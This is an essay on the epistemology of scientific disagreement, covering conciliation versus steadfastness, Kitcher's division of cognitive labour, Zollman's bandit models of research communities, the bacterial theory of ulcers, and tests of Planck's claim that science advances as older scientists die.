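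When disagreements are entangled, it is therefore hard for Ann to know whether Beth is her peer, but she is not justified in assuming that Beth is worse. Rival researchers can often judge each other better than Ann can judge Beth, because they can look for problems that both camps know how to check. In machine learning, both sides cared about error rates on examples held back from training. A supporter of support-vector machines who knew that LeCun's networks could read postcodes had a reason to take his judgement seriously, whatever she thought of guarantees. Even if she distrusted his judgement, she had to take account of his results, because a low error rate is evidence about the method itself.

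### The puzzle of scientific disagreement

Scientists often keep their views when their peers disagree, and philosophers of science often defend them for it. In *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025) ask how this can be right if the arguments for conciliation are also good. Their main example is a disagreement in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic between Johan Giesecke, who advised Sweden's public health agency, and Neil Ferguson, who led a response team at Imperial College London. The two scientists differed on what share of infected people would die and whether severe measures, such as closing schools, would much reduce deaths in the long run.

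Cocchiaro and Trpin reject several excuses for ignoring a peer's disagreement. Scientists who use different methods can still be peers if they are equally well placed to judge. Even if the evidence permits two opinions, a disagreement is a sign that at least one of them is inaccurate. Nor may a scientist stop treating a colleague as a peer just for disagreeing, since an undergraduate could use the same excuse to dismiss two professors who had won Fields Medals in mathematics. However, scientists who hold to their views keep different ideas under investigation, and some computer simulations suggest that this protects a community from settling too early on a false one.

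They conclude that scientists face pressure both to conciliate and to persist, and that no formula can settle every case. The main consideration is whether more evidence is likely. Two friends who disagree about whether a distant car was a Jeep or a Land Rover will probably learn nothing more, so they should conciliate. Two teams with rival explanations of a rare disease can expect further results, so it may be better for each to persist with its own.

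This is good advice about work, but it does not show that the teams should keep their credences. Christensen describes two equally good meteorologists who have studied the same data and put the chance of rain tomorrow at 55% and 45%. They will know the answer within a day, but that gives neither of them a reason to be more confident tonight. The medical teams could lower their credences and still continue their experiments. Borge and Lo Guercio note that a scientist can move her beliefs toward a peer's and still advocate a theory for the sake of research, an attitude the philosopher Will Fleisher calls endorsement.

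People may not defend an idea as well once they doubt it. *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness* cites a 2001 study in which groups with genuine dissent did better than groups where someone played devil's advocate. But the paper takes this as support for accepting an idea, which need not involve firmly believing it. The philosopher Catherine Elgin, whose position the paper defends, imagines a palaeontologist who gives up every claim his peers dispute and is left with too few premises to do palaeontology.

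Giesecke and Ferguson also advised the public. Cocchiaro and Trpin think it may well have been rational for both men to keep their views, but they quote research finding that stricter measures would have significantly reduced the human toll in Sweden. The benefits of disagreement among researchers are a poor reason to give a government confident advice. Each man could have kept developing his own analysis while telling ministers that a colleague with similar qualifications had reached a different conclusion.

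### Signs that both sides may be reasonable

Daniel Friedman and Dunja Šešelja argued in 2023 that higher-order evidence is especially important in "fast science", where governments need guidance before scientists can settle a dispute. They examined the disagreement between the World Health Organization and aerosol scientists over whether COVID-19 spreads through the air. On their account, scientists who disagree in such a crisis should consider evidence about the state of the debate as well as evidence about the virus.

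It is hard to tell when both sides of a dispute are reasonable, because the experts have usually taken a side and think that their opponents reason badly, while outsiders lack the knowledge to judge. Šešelja proposes some indicators that avoid this difficulty. One is that the camps favour different scientific values, for example when one theory has a wider scope and its rival fits better with accepted knowledge. Others are that the debate has lasted a long time, that the people on both sides are experts, and that there are many of them. These indicators do not prove that anyone is reasoning well, but Šešelja considers them typical of disputes in which both sides are.

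When the indicators are present, she thinks scientists have a duty of epistemic toleration. They may still believe the other camp is wrong, but they must interpret its position charitably, treat it as a possible challenge to their own, and keep exchanging criticism with it. They should not dismiss it as futile in lectures or funding decisions, and journal editors should not exclude its members for belonging to it. The duty ends when there are good reasons to think a line of research is futile.

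These demands are modest, and meeting them would have helped researchers who suspected that bacteria caused stomach ulcers. In 1983 an Australian medical society rejected Warren and Marshall's report for its conference, although it accepted 56 of the 67 submissions. But Šešelja's indicators might not have protected them, since most specialists had dropped the idea and only a few people were defending it. A new paradigm often begins with few supporters and a short history, so the indicators are better at showing that an established rival deserves a hearing than at showing that a newcomer does not. They can also wrongly suggest that a view deserves a hearing if a company or a political group pays experts to prolong a dispute.

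### Choosing between experts as an outsider

A minister listening to Giesecke and Ferguson, or to researchers who disagree about AI risk, may have no opinion of her own to revise. In 2001 the American philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how such a person could choose between experts. He suggested that she consider:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's
- how many other experts agree with each side
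- what other experts think of their competence, including the qualifications they have awarded them
- signs of bias or a personal interest in the answer
- the experts' track records.

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence for deciding which expert to trust. Someone who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. During a paradigm change, though, an expert's excellent record may come from problems that suit the old methods. Qualifications have a similar weakness, because the people who award them usually trained under the old paradigm.

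A researcher who wants to side with the majority of experts may not be able to tell what the majority thinks. Ferguson said in April 2020 that most epidemiologists agreed with him. Cocchiaro and Trpin doubt that anyone could have known this so early, when much of the relevant research had not yet been peer reviewed. Ferguson may have been thinking mainly of colleagues he knew, who may have shared his background and assumptions.

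A head count adds information only to the extent that the experts would have judged differently if the facts had been different. Suppose the minister starts with a credence of 0.5 in a theory, and each expert is twice as likely to support it if it is true as if it is false, and twice as likely to oppose it if it is false as if it is true. Four experts support the theory and one opposes it. If they judged independently, the odds in favor of the theory are 2⁴/2 = 8 to 1, so the minister's credence should rise to 0.89. But if three of the supporters are students who would have agreed with the fourth whatever he said, the four count as one, and the minister's credence should stay at 0.5. A student who would have spoken up after finding a mistake still adds some information.

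Elga uses the same reasoning to defend deferring to large majorities. If 99 peers independently get one answer to an arithmetic problem and you get another, you should become extremely confident that they are right. Most experts in 2005 doubted neural networks, but many had learned the same theory and tested their methods on the same small datasets. Counting their opinions as independent would have made the evidence against networks look much stronger than it was. The few laboratories that supported networks also shared many assumptions, so their agreement was weak evidence too.

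An expert who accepts a conclusion he had resisted gives the minister more evidence than one who had favoured it all along. Suppose a loyal supporter of neural networks had a 0.95 probability of praising the 2012 result if networks were the better method for vision, and 0.9 if they were not. His praise would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06. Suppose a sceptic such as Malik had a 0.5 probability of changing his mind if networks were better, but only 0.05 if they were not. His change of mind would have a likelihood ratio of 10. It would take more than 40 loyal supporters, each judging independently, to provide as much evidence.

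## Whether to keep working on a theory one thinks less likely

A researcher who lowers her credence in a theory because a peer disagrees still has to decide whether to keep working on it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that a field is often better off if some of its members work on theories they think are probably false.

Kitcher imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787, the phlogiston theory had a probability of 0.51 on the evidence and Lavoisier's new chemistry 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist worked only on the more probable theory, all of them would have worked on phlogiston that morning and switched to Lavoisier's theory as soon as the news arrived. Anyone in charge of chemistry would have wanted people working on both theories throughout. Kitcher agrees with Kuhn that Priestley probably held out for an unreasonably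 long time, but he thinks it did chemistry no harm that a few people tried everything they could to make the phlogiston theory work.

Kitcher thinks a chemist who wanted only to reach the truth herself, and ignored everyone else, would do best to pursue the theory she thought more probable. Working on the other theory makes sense only because she belongs to a community. He thinks the reply that every chemist can believe the better theory while some of them pursue the other leaves this out.

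### Dividing ten researchers between two theories

Suppose ten researchers want to find the cause of a disease. Either theory A is right, with probability 0.7, or theory B is, with probability 0.3. If n people work on the right theory, they find the cause with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ, so one person has a 50% chance and two have a 75% chance. People working on the wrong theory find nothing.

If all ten work on A, the field's chance of success is 0.7 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or about 70%. If six work on A and four on B, it is 0.7 × (1 − 0.5⁶) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or about 97%. The tenth person on A adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the field's chance of success, while the first person on B adds 15 points.

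Kitcher gives a general formula for this kind of case. If N is the number of researchers, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two theories, and k measures how much each extra person helps, the best number to put on the more probable theory is:

n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂) / 2k

Here k is ln 2, or about 0.69, so n is 5 + 0.61, and six is the best whole number. The first term is an equal split, and the second shifts people towards the more probable theory. The shift is larger if one theory is much more probable than the other or if each extra person helps only a little.

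Few researchers choose their topics for the good of the field, but Kitcher argues that selfish ones may divide themselves among theories almost as well. Suppose each of the ten researchers wants a prize for finding the answer, and everyone in the successful group is equally likely to win it.

| People on A | People on B | Field finds the answer | Each person on A wins | Each person on B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
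| 10 | 0 | 69.9% | 7.0% | none there |
| 9 | 1 | 84.9% | 7.8% | 15.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 92.2% | 8.7% | 11.3% |
| 7 | 3 | 95.7% | 9.9% | 8.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 97.0% | 11.5% | 7.0% |

When everyone works on A, anyone who moves to B more than doubles her chance of the prize. People keep moving until seven are on A and three are on B, because the next person to leave A would lower her chance from 9.9% to 7.0%. The field ends up with a 95.7% chance of success, close to the best possible and far better than if everyone had worked on the more probable theory.

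This does not work if a theory needs several people before it can make any progress. If B required at least three researchers, nobody would gain by switching to it alone, and all ten would stay on A. Kitcher's solution is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research may have done something similar for neural networks when it supported Hinton, LeCun and Bengio together.

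Scientists usually get credit for being first, and those who come second get little, however close they were. Michael Strevens offered an explanation in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He argued that rewards serve to spread effort across research programmes in the way that most benefits society, and that credit for priority does this well because a crowded programme is less attractive when many people are competing for the same credit.

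*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this defence assumes scientists can rely on one another's findings. In the example above, nobody announces a wrong answer. If researchers often did, the field would also need some of them to check results, and rewarding only the first discoverer gives them little reason to do that.

### How a field can settle too early

Kitcher assumes that researchers know how probable each theory is, but in practice they learn this partly by working on the theories. If everyone abandons a theory, nobody produces new evidence in its favour. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, studied this problem with a computer model that economists had proposed earlier. Philosophers call such models bandit models, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

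Each machine stands for a theory or method and pays out at a fixed rate that the simulated scientists, or agents, do not know. In a common version, each agent begins with a tally of imagined successes and failures for each machine, which gives her a first estimate of its rate. The agents then repeat four steps:

1. Each agent chooses the machine she thinks is better.
2. She tests it a number of times.
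3. She shares her results with the agents she is connected to.
4. Everyone adds the results they have seen to their tallies and revises their estimates.

Suppose the machines are two treatments, and A cures 60% of patients while B cures 50%. Everyone's tally starts at one success and one failure for each, so both estimates are 50%. One doctor tries A on ten patients and cures only four. If all her colleagues hear of this and have no other results for A, their estimate of A falls to 5/12, or about 42%. They all switch to B, which keeps curing about half of their patients. Their results with B can't correct their mistake about A, so they never go back.

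Such bad luck is fairly common, because a doctor who tries A on ten patients has about a one in six chance of curing four or fewer. If the doctors stood in a ring and each heard only from her two neighbours, those further away would not hear of the bad result at once, so some would still be testing A and could discover that it was better. Zollman found that in some contexts a community is more reliable when its members know less about one another's results. However, less connected communities take longer to agree.

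Giving agents very firm starting opinions can also keep a group working on both theories. Zollman later found that well-connected groups of stubborn agents did well, but poorly connected ones often failed to agree. Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that anything that keeps a field diverse can also delay its agreement on a successful theory.

Telling scientists to share less because of Zollman's model would be rash. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) reran such models with other settings for *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* and found that the benefit of fewer connections often disappeared. According to *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020), they concluded that the benefit arises only for hard problems, where the options are difficult to tell apart. The example of the two treatments suggests why. If the doctor had tried A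 on 100 patients instead of ten, the chance of a result bad enough to put everyone off would have been about one in sixty. Rosenstock and colleagues call reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation". Zollman (2025) himself now says the broad conclusion of this research is that there is no simple relation between how a community communicates and what it comes to believe.

### Separating what scientists believe from what they test

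Zollman's agents always test whatever they think is better, so their beliefs and their work change together. Justin, Šešelja and colleagues (2025), in *The Mix Matters*, separated the two to find out whether conciliation harms a group. One machine had a success rate of 0.501 and the other 0.500, and each agent ran 1,000 tests per round for 10,000 rounds. The problem is very hard because in 1,000 tests the better machine produces on average only one more success than the other, while luck alone commonly changes the count by about 16.

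The groups had between 3 and 12 agents, and everyone saw everyone else's results. After updating on those results, the agents also told one another their estimates. They responded to disagreement in one of three ways:

- Steadfast agents ignored the others' estimates, though they still used the others' data.
- Some conciliatory agents adopted the average of everyone's estimates.
- Other conciliatory agents kept their estimates but held them less firmly, as if they rested on fewer tests, so new evidence moved them further.

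The researchers combined each of these with three ways of choosing what to test. Some agents always tested their favourite. Others did the same except in 0.5% of rounds, when they tested the other machine. The rest followed "rational inertia", a rule from earlier work by Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja, and stayed with a machine until its rival had looked better for ten rounds. The researchers ran each combination 1,000 times and counted a run as a success if every agent ended up testing the better machine.

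When agents tested only their favourite, steadfast groups succeeded significantly more often than either kind of conciliatory group. Agents who averaged their estimates all had the same favourite, so they all tested the same machine. If early results misled them, nobody was left to discover the mistake. Those who merely held their estimates less firmly had a similar problem, because the same new data quickly moved them all to similar views.

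The difference vanished when agents tested the other machine in half a percent of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, this meant about 50 rounds per agent, or 50,000 tests, which was enough to keep conciliatory groups informed about both machines. With a ten-round delay before switching, all the groups did better than when they switched immediately, but steadfast groups kept an advantage. A 50-round delay nearly removed that advantage. Groups of ten then succeeded 95.7% of the time if steadfast and 93.1% if conciliatory.

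These results support keeping a variety of experiments, but scientists don't need to hold firmly different opinions to do so. A scientist can therefore consider her peers' views without harming her field, provided that she or someone else still tests the less popular option. The evidence is limited because Justin and colleagues used only one pair of success rates, which were so close that a group could easily settle on the wrong machine. They also note that occasional exploration may be far too expensive in experimental physics, and that it may be unethical to give patients a treatment that doctors believe is much worse.

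In 2010 the philosopher Igor Douven had reached a different result with another kind of model. His agents estimated a number and received a noisy measurement of it in each round. A steadfast agent's new estimate was halfway between her old one and the measurement. A conciliatory agent averaged her estimate with those of peers who were close to her, then gave that average 90% of the weight and the measurement 10%. Steadfast agents quickly got fairly close to the true value, but each new measurement could still shift their estimates considerably. Conciliatory agents took longer but eventually got much closer. Douven concluded that the right response to disagreement depends on whether speed or accuracy matters more.

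When agents in the slot-machine model tested only their favourite, those who averaged were faster and less accurate, whereas Douven found the reverse. One reason is that Douven's agents don't choose what to investigate. They all receive measurements of the same number whatever they believe, so agreeing too early cannot cut them off from the evidence. His two groups also differed in how much weight they gave new measurements, not only in whether they listened to peers. An agent who ignored peers but gave each new measurement only 10% of the weight would also be slow and steady. Douven's comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of conciliation, and the slot-machine model is a better guide for a researcher who must choose between two lines of work.

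### Whether anyone can work hard on a theory she doubts

Unlike simulated agents, real researchers can get discouraged, and they may need some commitment to a theory to get through years of failed experiments. Will Fleisher's *A Defense of Endorsement* describes a commitment that does not require belief, which he calls endorsement. He says that someone who endorses a theory typically asserts it in her research, feels obliged to defend it, uses it as a premise and plans her work around it. She sticks with it when the evidence turns against it for a while. She must think it could be true, but her credence in it can be well below 0.5.

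A researcher can endorse a theory for reasons that should not affect whether they believe it. Some of these reasons concern how promising the theory is as a subject of research. It may be easy to test or suggest a helpful analogy, as John Dalton's atomic theory did when people pictured atoms as billiard balls. Other reasons concern what other researchers are doing. If nobody is working on a theory, that may be a good reason to take it up, although Fleisher points out that it is also a reason to doubt that the theory is true.

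Fleisher limits endorsement to research. When a researcher places a bet, builds a machine or advises a government, she should act on her credences. At the same conference, she can report an experimental result for her audience to believe and defend a theory to start an argument, as long as they can tell which she is doing. *How to Endorse Conciliationism* uses the same idea to help philosophers who defend conciliation. They can lower their confidence in their view when able colleagues reject it and still develop it.

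The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson finds this spineless. A speaker might, for example, tell a conference that her theory is correct and then admit over drinks that she is only 40% confident of it. Fleisher replies that defending an idea one knows may be wrong takes both courage and humility. This is a fair answer if her listeners understand that researchers may defend theories they don't believe. A journalist in the audience might not understand this, and could easily report that she believes the claim.

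A more practical objection is that people cannot work hard on a theory they do not believe. Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt, who studied a dispute over the fossil species *Homo floresiensis*, argued in 2013 that holding firm encourages scientists to look for new evidence and examine existing evidence more closely. Justin and colleagues answer that looking for evidence is an action, and that the benefit comes from persisting with the work rather than from the belief. That is logically right, but a scientist who stops believing a theory may also lose the will to keep working on it. In the 2001 study, genuine dissenters helped a group more than a devil's advocate did, which gives some reason to worry about this.

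Even so, half-hearted work on a neglected theory can contribute more than enthusiastic work on a crowded one. Suppose doubt halves a researcher's effort, so that she counts as half a person in the example of the ten. As the only person on theory B, she adds 0.3 × (1 − 0.5^0.5), or almost 9 percentage points, to the field's chance of success. As the tenth person on theory A, she would add less than a tenth of a point, even at full effort. Fleisher also allows people to consider their own motivation when they decide what to endorse. The best people to work on an unlikely theory are often those who like it anyway, perhaps because they invented it, as long as they don't let this raise their credence in it.

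### The bacterial theory of stomach ulcers

Zollman illustrated his models with the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers. In the usual account, researchers disagreed about whether bacteria or stomach acid caused ulcers until 1954, when Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in the stomachs of 1,180 people. On this account, if fewer doctors had heard about his study, some might have kept looking for bacteria.

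Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether anyone had still been working on the bacterial theory. They searched a large medical database for English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. Of the 162 papers they analysed, 145 contained "acid" or a related word. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. The search excluded other languages and could have missed papers that the database had labelled badly, but its results are strong evidence that most researchers had dropped the theory before Palmer's study appeared.

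Researchers had dropped the bacterial theory of ulcers for several reasons. Early in the twentieth century, two researchers had each blamed a particular kind of bacterium, but others could not reproduce their results. One of them, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection began in places such as the teeth and tonsils and recommended removing them surgically. From 1943 surgeons could treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, which appeared to work well. Many doctors also blamed stress, especially once ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War.

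In 1940 Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned that a certain kind of stain was unsuitable for detecting them. Palmer later used that kind of stain, even though he cited their paper. Radomski and colleagues argue that if many people had been following the question closely, somebody would probably have noticed the problem. Sharing a mistaken result widely also gives more people the chance to find the mistake. They conclude that the case does not show that too much communication is harmful, and they doubt that historians will easily find one that does.

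The case fits Kitcher's argument much better. Almost everyone was working on acid or stress, and too few people followed up Freedberg and Barron. An earlier study by Šešelja and Christian Straßer concluded that the bacterial theory was still worth pursuing in the 1950s, because its supporters had good answers to the main objections and clear experiments to do. Doctors in 1950 could reasonably have thought bacteria an unlikely cause of ulcers, but the field still needed a few people to look for them with the right stain.

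### Choosing without knowing what others are doing

A researcher cannot assign her colleagues to theories, and she may not know which ones they have chosen. Kitcher notes that if she knows nothing about their choices, she maximises her chance of working on the successful theory by choosing the more probable one. But if all ten researchers in the example reason this way, they all choose A, and the field is back to a 70% chance of success.

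They would do much better to choose at random. If each independently picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, the field succeeds about 95% of the time. In practice, differences in taste and training can have the same effect. This also supports Kuhn's view that scientists may weigh simplicity, scope and the other criteria differently. If the two astronomers of 1560 had weighed them identically, they would both have worked on the same system.

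A researcher can usually get a rough idea of how many people work on each theory from conference programmes, job advertisements and recent papers. In the example, she should join B once she thinks A has at least two more people than B. If B had a probability of only 0.05, she should join it once A was ahead by five. These leads are small because the example assumes that a lone researcher working on the right theory has a 50% chance of success. With a more realistic 10%, A would have to be ahead by 9 people when B has a probability of 0.3, and by 28 when it has a probability of 0.05. A rough estimate of the numbers is therefore enough, and in a large field the next recruit should often work on an unlikely theory that has no supporters. The main exceptions are theories too improbable to be worth anyone's time and those that one person cannot advance alone.

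But her colleagues may also notice that nobody is working on B, and if all ten researchers moved there together, the field's chance would fall to 30%. Before she moves, she should ask whether she has a skill, an instrument or a liking for the theory that most of the others lack. She should also expect to stay for a while, as agents with rational inertia do, because if everyone reacts to each new result, one theory or the other will keep losing all its researchers.

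A researcher's decision to work on a theory she thinks less likely should not change what she tells people who depend on her judgement. A doctor who decided in 1950 to look for stomach bacteria because few others were doing so would still have been right to offer her patients the best available treatment for acid.

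## Whether scientists change their minds or are replaced

Joseph Priestley was still defending phlogiston when he died in 1804. Max Planck, the German physicist who began quantum theory, thought that scientific disputes usually end this way. A new truth, he wrote in his scientific autobiography, "does not triumph by convincing its opponents and making them see the light", but because they eventually die and the next generation grows up used to it. People now usually shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time". In another passage, Planck said only that opponents rarely convert.

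Planck's principle claims both that older scientists resist new theories more than younger ones do and that a field changes because new members replace old ones, rather than because people change their minds. Either claim could be true without the other. Older scientists might take five years longer to accept a theory but still accept it long before they retire. Or scientists of every age might be equally stubborn, and a new theory might win only because students choose it.

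Retirement and death change a field's views slowly. If careers last 40 years and a field stays the same size, about 2.5% of its members leave each year. If no existing member changed their mind but every newcomer accepted the new theory, only a quarter of the field would accept it after ten years, and half after twenty. In the ImageNet competition, deep networks went from a surprise winner in 2012 to almost every entry in 2014, when retirement would have replaced about 5% of researchers. The competition probably exaggerates the speed of the change, because teams could choose whether to enter and people can use a method without believing much about it, but retirement and death still explain very little of the change.

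### Darwin's contemporaries and the geologists

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond published the best-known test of the first claim in 1978. They studied how British scientists responded to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, the study followed the written opinions of 78 scientists until 1869 and showed that age had no influence on whether they accepted evolution. That summary seems too strong, since those who rejected evolution were on average about ten years older than those who accepted it.

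Age can have little influence on whether scientists accept a theory even when those who reject it are ten years older on average. Suppose, as an invented example, that the scientists who accepted evolution averaged 40 years old and those who rejected it averaged 50, with a standard deviation of 12 years in each group. If we picked one scientist from each group at random, the one who rejected evolution would be older only about 72% of the time. If three-quarters of the scientists accepted evolution, age would account for about 12% of the variation in acceptance.

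The study is also relevant to Planck's second claim. Most scientists who were already working in 1859 and accepted evolution by 1869 must have changed their minds, which Planck thought was rare.

In geology, older scientists may even have accepted a new theory sooner than younger ones. Peter Messeri found this pattern for plate tectonics in 1988. One possible reason is that a geologist with a secure post and reputation had less to lose by supporting an idea that many colleagues had ridiculed.

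### What happens when a leading scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) accept that tests of this kind have found little support for Planck's view. They suggest that everyone may have too much to lose by ignoring a real revolution, and that powerful individuals may have more influence over ordinary research within a settled framework. To investigate that influence, they studied what happened to small areas of biomedical research after a leading scientist died.

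"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examined 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still active in research. The researchers used software that groups papers by their words and subject labels to find 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked. They matched these with about 31,000 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. If papers in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any difference that appears after a death is an effect of that death.

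After a star scientist died, the number of papers by her former collaborators fell by 20.7% compared with the matched subfields, while the number by people who had never written with her rose by 8.6%. Non-collaborators had written almost nine-tenths of the papers before her death, so the total rose by about 5%, though this estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change.

The new papers were often important. The number of papers by non-collaborators that later ranked in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter barely changed. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. These newcomers worked on the subfield's main problems but drew on more recent research and mostly did not cite the subfield's earlier work.

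These results fit the idea that a star's presence keeps other people out, but not that she does so by controlling money or journals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that judge grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders are reluctant to challenge someone so accomplished. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the death of a star with more citations than the median, compared with about 4%, which could be chance, after the death of a star with fewer.

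A star scientist's collaborators may still keep outsiders away after the star dies. After the deaths of the more eminent stars, entry by outsiders rose by 14% where few of the star's collaborators had served on grant panels and did not rise where more had. Entry also rose less in subfields whose members worked closely together or on very similar topics. The researchers warn that these comparisons show only correlations, and many of the differences are not statistically significant.

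The star may just have been very good at her work, so none of this shows that she refused to listen to good arguments. In the earlier example of ten researchers competing for a prize, people avoided the crowded theory because they were less likely to win there. Outsiders might avoid a star's subfield for the same reason and enter when she dies, without anyone changing their mind or needing to.

Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that the newcomers radically changed what people in the subfield believed, and they describe biomedicine in this period as normal science. The newcomers also did not publish more in total, so other subfields lost some of the work that the stars' subfields gained. The effect came mostly from stars who died relatively young and was small and uncertain for older ones, whereas Planck's explanation might have led us to expect the opposite. They concluded in a working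 paper that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long", but in the published article they call the consequences for society ambiguous.

### Who entered neural network research

A field can also change because it grows. If it doubles in size and all the newcomers accept a new theory, half of its members will accept the theory even if nobody has retired or changed their mind. This happened to some extent in neural network research, which had perhaps a few hundred researchers in the early 1970s, after the perceptron controversy, and several thousand by the end of the 1980s.

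Rappa and Debackere (1991), in *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, asked these researchers how they had come to the subject. They sent questionnaires to 2,037 people in 35 countries in 1990, and 720 replied. They classified a quarter of the respondents as pioneers, who had started before the field was widely accepted. Among the 377 academics they analysed further, nearly 70% of the pioneers had been students when they started, compared with about 54% of those who came later.

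This gives some support to the view that new approaches depend on people who have not yet committed to another. But about three in ten pioneers already had their final degree, with an average of eight years' professional experience. Pioneers with and without a final degree gave similar reasons for their choice. They cared more than later entrants about whether the subject was interesting, and less about funding, recognition and what leading researchers thought. Learning Planet Institute's *Quantifying the rise and fall of research fields* (2022) similarly describes pioneers in several technical fields as young, interdisciplinary and willing to take risks.

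Rappa and Debackere point out that the pioneers who started after graduating were about ten years older, so more of them might have retired before the survey. Such losses would explain the whole difference only if these older pioneers were only half as likely as the student pioneers to remain in the field until 1990. Retirement alone probably did not remove that many, since someone who started at 34 in 1970 was only 54 in 1990. But more of them may have gone back to their earlier subjects, and the survey could not reach anyone who had left the field. It also relied on people's memories of why they had made a decision years before.

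The survey is also limited as evidence about good judgement because it leaves out students who joined equally unpopular fields that came to nothing. The pioneers of neural networks now look perceptive because neural networks succeeded. The survey also did not cover what researchers outside the field believed about neural networks, so it cannot show whether any of them had resisted neural networks unreasonably.

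### Large studies of ageing and new ideas

In May 2026, Haochuan Cui and colleagues published a study of 12.5 million scientists in *Science*. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) summarises their results. As scientists get older, their papers more often connect previously unlinked ideas, but less often displace earlier work. The average age of the papers they cite rises by about a month for each year of their careers.

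James Evans, one of the researchers, says that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". The citation figure suggests a milder effect. The average age of the papers a scientist cites rises by one month per year, or a little more than three years over a 40-year career. If she stopped reading and cited the same papers for the rest of her life, it would rise by twelve months per year, so scientists replace old references with newer ones almost fast enough to keep up.

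The finding is not new. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) reported that professors cite steadily older literature from age 41 onward. Physics Today's *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas* (2015) describes how Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya traced when common phrases first appeared in biomedical papers and found that younger scientists were more likely to use new ones.

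The claim about displacing earlier work depends on a measure called the disruption index. Take a paper and count three groups of later papers. Let i be the number that cite it but none of its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The index is:

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

A disruption index near 1 is supposed to mean that a paper made its predecessors unnecessary. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, argue that it shows only a change in what people cite. A paper cited by only three others, two of which don't cite its references, scores 0.33, but that doesn't make it revolutionary. In the data behind the *Science* study, the countries with the highest share of disruptive papers were Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%). China had 26.9%, although its scientists' careers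 were about as long. Larrègue and Gingras think the index may partly reflect how scientists in small or poorly funded systems choose their references.

They also reject the claim that American scientists began citing older work because mandatory retirement ended in 1994. The difference in the average age of references between the United States and Britain was statistically significant in only two years, when it was about 0.3 years. That average rose steadily in both countries, starting well before 1994. This is a strong criticism of the index and of the retirement claim, but it does not refute the finding that individual scientists cite older work as they age.

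Individual scientists also differ from that average. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measured how quickly scientists move into new fields as they publish more. By their measure, a tenfold increase in papers went with about a fivefold increase in fields for the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, but less than a twofold increase for one specialist physicist. They found that scientists who kept moving were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper late in their careers as specialists were early on. However, they used the same doubtful index, and people who like new ideas may be more likely to change fields in the first place.

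Comparing age groups can also hide a decline with age. Ohio State University's *Scientists hit their creative peak early in their careers* explains that the least innovative biomedical researchers tend to stop publishing early, so the older group is mostly people who were unusually good when they were young. Economists who followed the same people over time found that late-career papers received one-half to two-thirds fewer citations than early ones, according to University at Albany's *Mapping Innovation, Output in the Publishing Life Cycle* (2022).

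All these studies measure what scientists write and cite. Even if a scientist's papers become less original as she gets older, she can still accept a better theory when someone else proposes one. To test Planck's claim directly, researchers would have to record what the same people believed before and after the evidence changed, as Hull and his colleagues tried to do.

### Why established researchers might resist

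An established researcher has skills that a new approach may make less useful. Suppose her present work is worth 1 a year, and switching would mean two years of learning that produce nothing, followed by work worth 1.5 a year. If she has 20 years left, switching is worth 27 and staying is worth 20. If she has five years left, switching is worth 4.5 and staying is worth 5. A student would need two years to learn either approach, so he should choose the new one. The best choice can therefore differ among these three people even if they all have the same credence in the new theory.

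Rappa and Debackere add that senior researchers risk their reputations if they take up an unorthodox idea that fails, while people expect students to make mistakes. These are reasonable grounds for choosing different work, but they aren't evidence about which theory is true. A researcher who has good reasons to keep using her old methods may mistakenly treat those reasons as grounds for doubting the new ones.

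Another common explanation is that a few people control journals and funds. This can explain how their resistance slows a whole field, as may have happened when conferences rejected papers on neural networks. But it does not explain why they resisted, and Azoulay and colleagues found that very few of the star scientists they studied had this kind of control.

Resistance can also be rational. A theory that has succeeded for decades deserves a high prior, and an older researcher may have seen many promising rivals fail. Like the more sceptical of the two astronomers of 1560, she needs more evidence before she favours a new theory. Suppose she puts the odds against it at 99 to 1, a younger colleague puts them at 4 to 1, and each new result is ten times as probable if the theory is right. He will favour the theory after one result, but she will still be undecided after two. She looks stubborn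 for a while, but both are following Bayes' rule.

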